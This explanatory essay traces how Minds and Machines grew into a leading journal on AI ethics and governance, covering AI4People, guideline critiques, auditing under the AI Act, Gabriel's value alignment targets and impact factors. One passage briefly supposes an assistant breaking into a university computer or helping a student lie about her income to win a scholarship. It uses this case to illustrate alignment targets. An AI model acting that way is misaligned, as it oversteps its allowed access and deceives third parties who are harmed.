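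Other journals also grew. *AI & Society*, an older journal on the social effects of AI, filled 508 pages with its first two issues of 2020. Its first five issues of 2025 filled 4,212 pages, judging by the Koninklijke Bibliotheek's catalogue, where the sixth begins on page 4213. The average issue had more than tripled in length. *AI and Ethics*, which published its first volume in 2021, had 50 articles in its 2026 volume by early January, according to dblp, almost as many as the 51 that *Minds and Machines* published on all subjects in 2024.

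With so many more ethics papers in circulation, an editor with exactly Wheeler's tastes would probably have received and accepted more of them. The journal also added ethics papers without publishing fewer on its older subjects, which fits this explanation. A deliberate change of direction would more likely have pushed out some of the older work.

But *AI & Society* and *AI and Ethics* specialise in the subject, so their size shows how much people were writing about it, not how a general philosophy journal would have responded. An editor who wanted to keep *Minds and Machines* as it was could have referred such authors to those journals. The editor's influence is also not fully separate from the field's, since the encyclopedia's examples from 2018 include a paper by Taddeo and Floridi.

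A fairer comparison would apply the same counting rule to a philosophy journal with similar interests that did not change editor in 2016. If its share of ethics and governance papers also rose from almost nothing to about three in ten by 2020, the growth of the field would be enough to explain the rise at *Minds and Machines*. A much smaller rise would suggest a cause specific to *Minds and Machines*, such as its editor, its guest editors or the authors it already had.

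## Which papers on AI ethics and governance made the journal's new reputation?

About three in ten of the journal's recent articles are on ethics and governance, but its reputation there rests mostly on a few papers from 2018 to 2021. AI4People proposed principles for AI. Thilo Hagendorff doubted that such principles change what anyone does, and Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi proposed using audits to put them into practice. Iason Gabriel asked whose values an AI system should follow when people disagree.

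### AI4People

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, gave five principles for AI and 20 recommendations, mostly for European policymakers. They did not derive the principles from a moral theory. They collected 47 principles from six existing documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles, a House of Lords committee report and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies. They then compared the 47 with the four standard principles of medical ethics, and concluded that those four, plus a new one, covered them all:

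- Beneficence means that AI should promote well-being, human dignity and a sustainable planet.
- Non-maleficence means preventing harm, whether accidental or deliberate, including invasions of privacy.
- Autonomy means that people keep the power to choose which decisions they hand over to machines, and can take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.
- Justice means sharing the benefits of AI and avoiding discrimination.
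- Explicability, the new principle, means that people can find out how a system works and who is responsible for it.

The argument for explicability is that the other four principles depend on it. For example, if a program rejects someone's loan application, that person can't tell whether the decision was just unless somebody can explain it.

The neat fit between the 47 principles and the five is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because almost any moral principle about technology falls under "do good" or "do no harm". Floridi and colleagues found three different aims under justice alone (correcting past discrimination, sharing benefits and preventing new harms), so two governments could endorse the same five principles and pass very different laws.

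The recommendations were more specific and included procedures for courts to examine algorithmic decisions, compensation for people whom AI harms, and an EU oversight agency similar to the one for medicines. But the article also warned that fear or clumsy regulation could lead society to use AI too little, and it recommended zones where companies could test AI under lighter rules.

Floridi chaired the committee that wrote the article. The project belonged to Atomium, the European Institute for Science, Media and Democracy, which traces it to a 2017 meeting between Floridi and the institute's president. Atomium lists eight founding members: Audi, Elsevier, Facebook, Fujitsu, Google, Intesa SanPaolo, Johnson & Johnson and Microsoft. It says that it and these members "initially supported" the project, but doesn't give amounts. The article thanks Atomium for its "generous support" and the project's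 partners for their feedback, but does not name the companies. Several of them stood to gain or lose from AI regulation, though the recommendations included compulsory liability insurance for some AI products, which companies were unlikely to have asked for.

The journal received *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* on 28 October 2018 and accepted it five days later, on 2 November, according to the dates printed in the article. The journal's median time to a first decision was later 27 days. Outside reviewers would have had very little time to assess the 19-page article, though the editors may have given weight to the thirteen experts who had already agreed on the text. It would be useful to know who made the decision, since Taddeo was Floridi's deputy at Oxford.

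### Its effect on EU policy

The clearest effect was on the European Commission's ethics guidelines, which the Commission had asked the 52 members of its High-Level Expert Group on AI to write. The group's draft of December 2018 listed the same five principles and credited AI4People with having "proposed and justified" them. Floridi belonged to the group, and Atomium-EISMD says many other members of the project did too. The ideas may therefore have reached the draft through these people rather than through the journal, which had published the article only three weeks earlier.

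The final guidelines of April 2019 had four principles. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists them as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Beneficence was no longer a separate principle. Atomium-EISMD says that the group "fully adopted" the framework, but that could be true only of the draft.

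Atomium also claims that the project was at the origin of the EU's AI Act, although its launch notice had said that AI4People did not aim to define new regulations. The Commission did build on the guidelines in its 2020 white paper on AI, and on both documents in its 2021 proposal for the Act. But the proposal's central idea was to set stricter rules for riskier systems. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, trace that idea to publications such as the white paper and a report by Germany's Data Ethics Commission. The proposal also left out the new oversight agency that AI4People had wanted, and instead provided for a board of national and Commission representatives, chaired by the Commission.

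### Do guidelines bind anyone?

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 sets of guidelines, including AI4People. The version the journal published in 2020 covered 22. Hagendorff searched academic databases and the web for recent documents and kept those that covered AI ethics broadly and mattered internationally, leaving out most company policies except well-known ones such as Google's. A table recorded which issues each document discussed, ignoring passing mentions unless the document was very short. According to the summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, privacy and fairness each appeared in 82% of the documents in the published version, and accountability in 77%.

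Hagendorff noticed that the most common issues were ones that already had technical fixes, such as software that checks a model for bias. Issues that required changes in business or politics came up less often. Only one of the 21 documents covered the hidden harms of AI, such as the poorly paid work of labelling training data, and only the Montreal Declaration discussed democratic control. None discussed industry funding of AI research, which is awkward for AI4People given its founding members.

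One of the omissions Hagendorff reported is doubtful. He wrote that no guideline discussed existential threats from AI, but his sample included the Asilomar Principles, and Floridi and colleagues cite the warnings in those principles about an AI arms race and AI that repeatedly improves itself. Hagendorff also suggested that real experts found the idea of strong AI "rather absurd", which no longer fairly describes expert opinion.

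The main criticism was that guidelines rarely affect what people do. Someone who breaks them may lose some reputation or membership of a professional body, but usually nothing more. Guidelines can even do harm, because companies can point to them to persuade lawmakers that binding rules are unnecessary.

As evidence, Hagendorff cited an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The participants decided what to do in situations involving, for example, user data or honesty to a customer. Some had seen the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and others had not. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' answers.

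This result supports only part of the charge. It suggests that showing people a code does little to change their decisions, but guidelines can also work through lawmakers, regulators and company rules. AI4People may not have changed any programmer's behaviour, but its principles quickly reached a Commission expert group. That group's guidelines were also voluntary, however, so this influence did not yet answer the complaint that nobody had to obey them.

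### Audits and the AI Act

The expert group next produced a checklist, which the European Commission describes as a self-assessment tool for developers and users of AI. In *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, Mökander and Floridi (2021) proposed a more demanding process, in which someone independent of a system's day-to-day management checks whether its behaviour is consistent with stated principles. The auditor can examine the reasons for using the system, its source code or its effects on people. The audit should continue while the system is in use, since its behaviour may change.

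Auditing partly answers Hagendorff's criticism, because it turns a promise of fairness into something an outsider can test. However, Mökander and Floridi listed 16 constraints on it. Among them, people disagree about principles, auditors may lack access to information, and a powerful company may not correct a fault that an audit has found. Mökander and Floridi therefore wanted governments to authorise independent auditing agencies and keep the power to penalise companies, which could otherwise refuse an audit or ignore its result.

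The AI Act offered legal force. Under the 2021 proposal, a company with a high-risk system had to show that it met the legal requirements before selling it, in what the law calls a conformity assessment. Mökander and colleagues interpreted the proposal as a plan for a Europe-wide auditing system under another name. For a program that ranks job applicants, the procedure would have been roughly as follows:

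1. The company documents the program's purpose, the methods used to develop it and the main design choices.
2. The company checks the program against the requirements itself. If the program complies only partly, or no agreed technical standards exist yet, an outside auditor that a national authority has approved does so.
3. The company signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which lets it sell the program throughout the EU.
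4. After the sale, the company monitors how the program performs, reports serious incidents within 15 days and corrects or withdraws the program if it breaks the rules.

Mökander and colleagues thought the proposal was a good start but found seven areas that needed work. Some requirements were unrealistic, such as that training data be "free of errors". Others were vague, such as the rule that companies keep records for an "appropriate" period. The proposal also gave no guidance on choosing between definitions of fairness that can't all be met at once. The rule about who assesses compliance was circular, since a company could assess its own program only if the program complied, which the assessment was meant to establish.

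Their most serious concern was that most high-risk systems would go through internal checks, with the details hidden from the public. Volkswagen had installed software to cheat emissions tests, and an AI company might be tempted to do something similar. The proposal did include fines for giving misleading information to the authorities, of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. This is a real advance on voluntary guidelines, but if the company does the checking, Hagendorff's worry about self-regulation still applies to much of the process. Floridi co-wrote AI4People and both auditing papers, so one of the people being criticised also helped write the journal's main reply.

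### Gabriel on value alignment

An audit needs a standard, and the papers on auditing leave open who should set it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, addressed this question for AI in general. Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system act in accordance with the right human instructions, interests or values. Gabriel, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, distinguished six possible targets. They give different results if, for example, a student tells an AI assistant to get her a scholarship:

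- **Instructions.** The assistant does literally what she says. It might break into the university's computer and add her name to the list of winners.
- **Expressed intentions.** The assistant works out that she meant a strong application, and writes one. But if she intends to lie about her income, it helps her lie.
- **Revealed preferences.** The assistant infers what she wants from her behaviour. She has spent every evening watching films, so it concludes that she prefers films to scholarships.
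- **Informed preferences.** The assistant does what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. It might suggest a scholarship that suits her better, but a rational, well-informed person can still want to cheat.
- **Interests.** The assistant does what is objectively good for her. The money would be good for her, even if she got it by lying and a poorer student lost it.
- **Values.** The assistant does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. It helps her write the best honest application she can.

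Gabriel favoured the last target because moral principles can combine the others. They can leave people free to direct the AI while setting limits that protect everyone else. They can also cover concerns outside any user's wishes or interests, such as animal welfare.

This raises the question of which principles to use. Some researchers hoped to postpone that choice by building AI that could accept any set of values later. Gabriel doubted that this would work, because the method of building a system may favour some values over others. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. That is closer to utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise happiness, than to a theory of rights, which forbids some acts even when they would increase overall happiness.

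Gabriel argued that the aim should be to find a fair way of choosing principles, not to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even if philosophers found that theory, they could not convince everyone, and building it into powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagreed. Gabriel considered three proposals for choosing principles fairly.

The first is to look for principles that people already share, even if their reasons differ. Human rights are the best candidate, since religious and secular traditions both support them. But the most widely supported rights mostly prohibit actions, so they give an AI system little guidance about which goals to pursue. Gabriel also considered the overlap between published AI guidelines, including the work of AI4People, and thought it too early to call this a consensus. People who agree on the word "fairness" may disagree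 about whether it covers only how a system makes decisions or also who gains from them. Most of the guidelines also came from rich countries, and many came from companies.

The second proposal borrows John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thought they would probably want AI to be safe and under human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. The method is fair by design, but the choice is hypothetical, so someone still has to judge what people would choose.

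The third is to combine people's actual views, by adding up their preferences or by voting. Adding them up runs into a problem the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Suppose three voters rank privacy, accuracy and low cost as goals for a public AI system. The first ranks them in that order, the second chooses accuracy, then cost, then privacy, and the third chooses cost, then privacy, then accuracy. Two of the three prefer privacy to accuracy, two prefer accuracy to cost, and two prefer cost to privacy, so no goal wins overall. Gabriel thought that voting and public debate could still make a choice of principles legitimate, but people would first have to agree on who votes and how.

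### Newer papers

Hagendorff's 2024 review for the journal mapped the ethics of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. It sorted the concerns in the literature into 378 issues under 19 topics and ranked them by how often they came up. The topics went well beyond those in the 2018 and 2019 guidelines and included invented facts, harmful content and alignment.

A 2025 paper by Markus Langer and co-authors applied signal detection theory to human oversight, which many guidelines and the AI Act require. The theory separates sensitivity (how well people can tell errors from correct results) from response bias (how readily they report an error). The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real errors a person flags, F is the share of correct results they wrongly flag, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve.

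Suppose an AI system rejects 100 job applicants, 10 of them wrongly. One reviewer flags 9 of the 10 errors but also 45 of the 90 correct rejections, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. Another flags only 3 errors and 2 correct rejections, for a d′ of about 1.5. The second reviewer is slightly better at telling errors from correct rejections, but the first catches three times as many errors by objecting much more often. Training people to spot errors and encouraging them to speak up are therefore different remedies. When the errors are unfair decisions, someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count them.

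In a 2025 paper closer to the journal's older interests, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein asked when something inside a language model counts as a belief. They proposed four conditions: the internal state should be reasonably accurate, cohere with the model's other such states, work the same way across different subjects, and influence what the model does. In practice, a reliable way to read a model's beliefs could help reveal when its answers contradict them. In 2026 Calvano and co-authors returned to the AI Act.

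### The impact factor

A journal's impact factor for a given year is the average number of citations that its articles from the previous two years received that year. For *Minds and Machines* it was reportedly 0.514 for 2016, and it reached 7.4 for 2022. MyHuiban's *Journal Information* listed it as 4.2 in July 2024, and the directory listed 3.4 by December 2025. The directory does not list the years these figures are for, but new impact factors come out each June, so they are probably for 2023 and 2024.

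The 2022 figure of 7.4 is based on citations that year to articles from 2020 and 2021, including Hagendorff's and Gabriel's papers and a commentary by Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The journal published about 56 articles in those two years, so the figure implies roughly 414 citations. A single paper with 100 citations would account for about 1.8 points. If these three papers had 100 each, the other 53 would average only 2.2. If they had 78 each, the others would average 3.4, the same as the figure in the latest listing.

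These are only estimates, partly because the official count may treat commentaries differently from research articles, but the later figures are consistent with them. The 2023 impact factor no longer counts articles from 2020. If it was 4.2, the implied number of citations fell by about 40%, to roughly 248, even though the number of articles rose slightly. A few papers therefore probably contributed a lot to the 2022 peak. They can't explain the whole rise since 2016, because the later impact factor of 3.4, which also excludes articles from 2020, is still more than six times 0.514.

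Journal Metrics' *Journal decision profile*, updated in August 2026, gives the journal a score of 7.5, but this probably isn't a recovery from the 3.4. Although the formula is much the same, the citations come from OpenAlex, an open database with its own coverage, so the two scores aren't comparable.

Around the time of the 2022 peak, the journal also ranked first for philosophy in the citation database Scopus. The ranking is weak evidence of its standing among philosophers, because computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers also cite papers on AI ethics, which have a much larger audience than papers on the metaphysics of computation.
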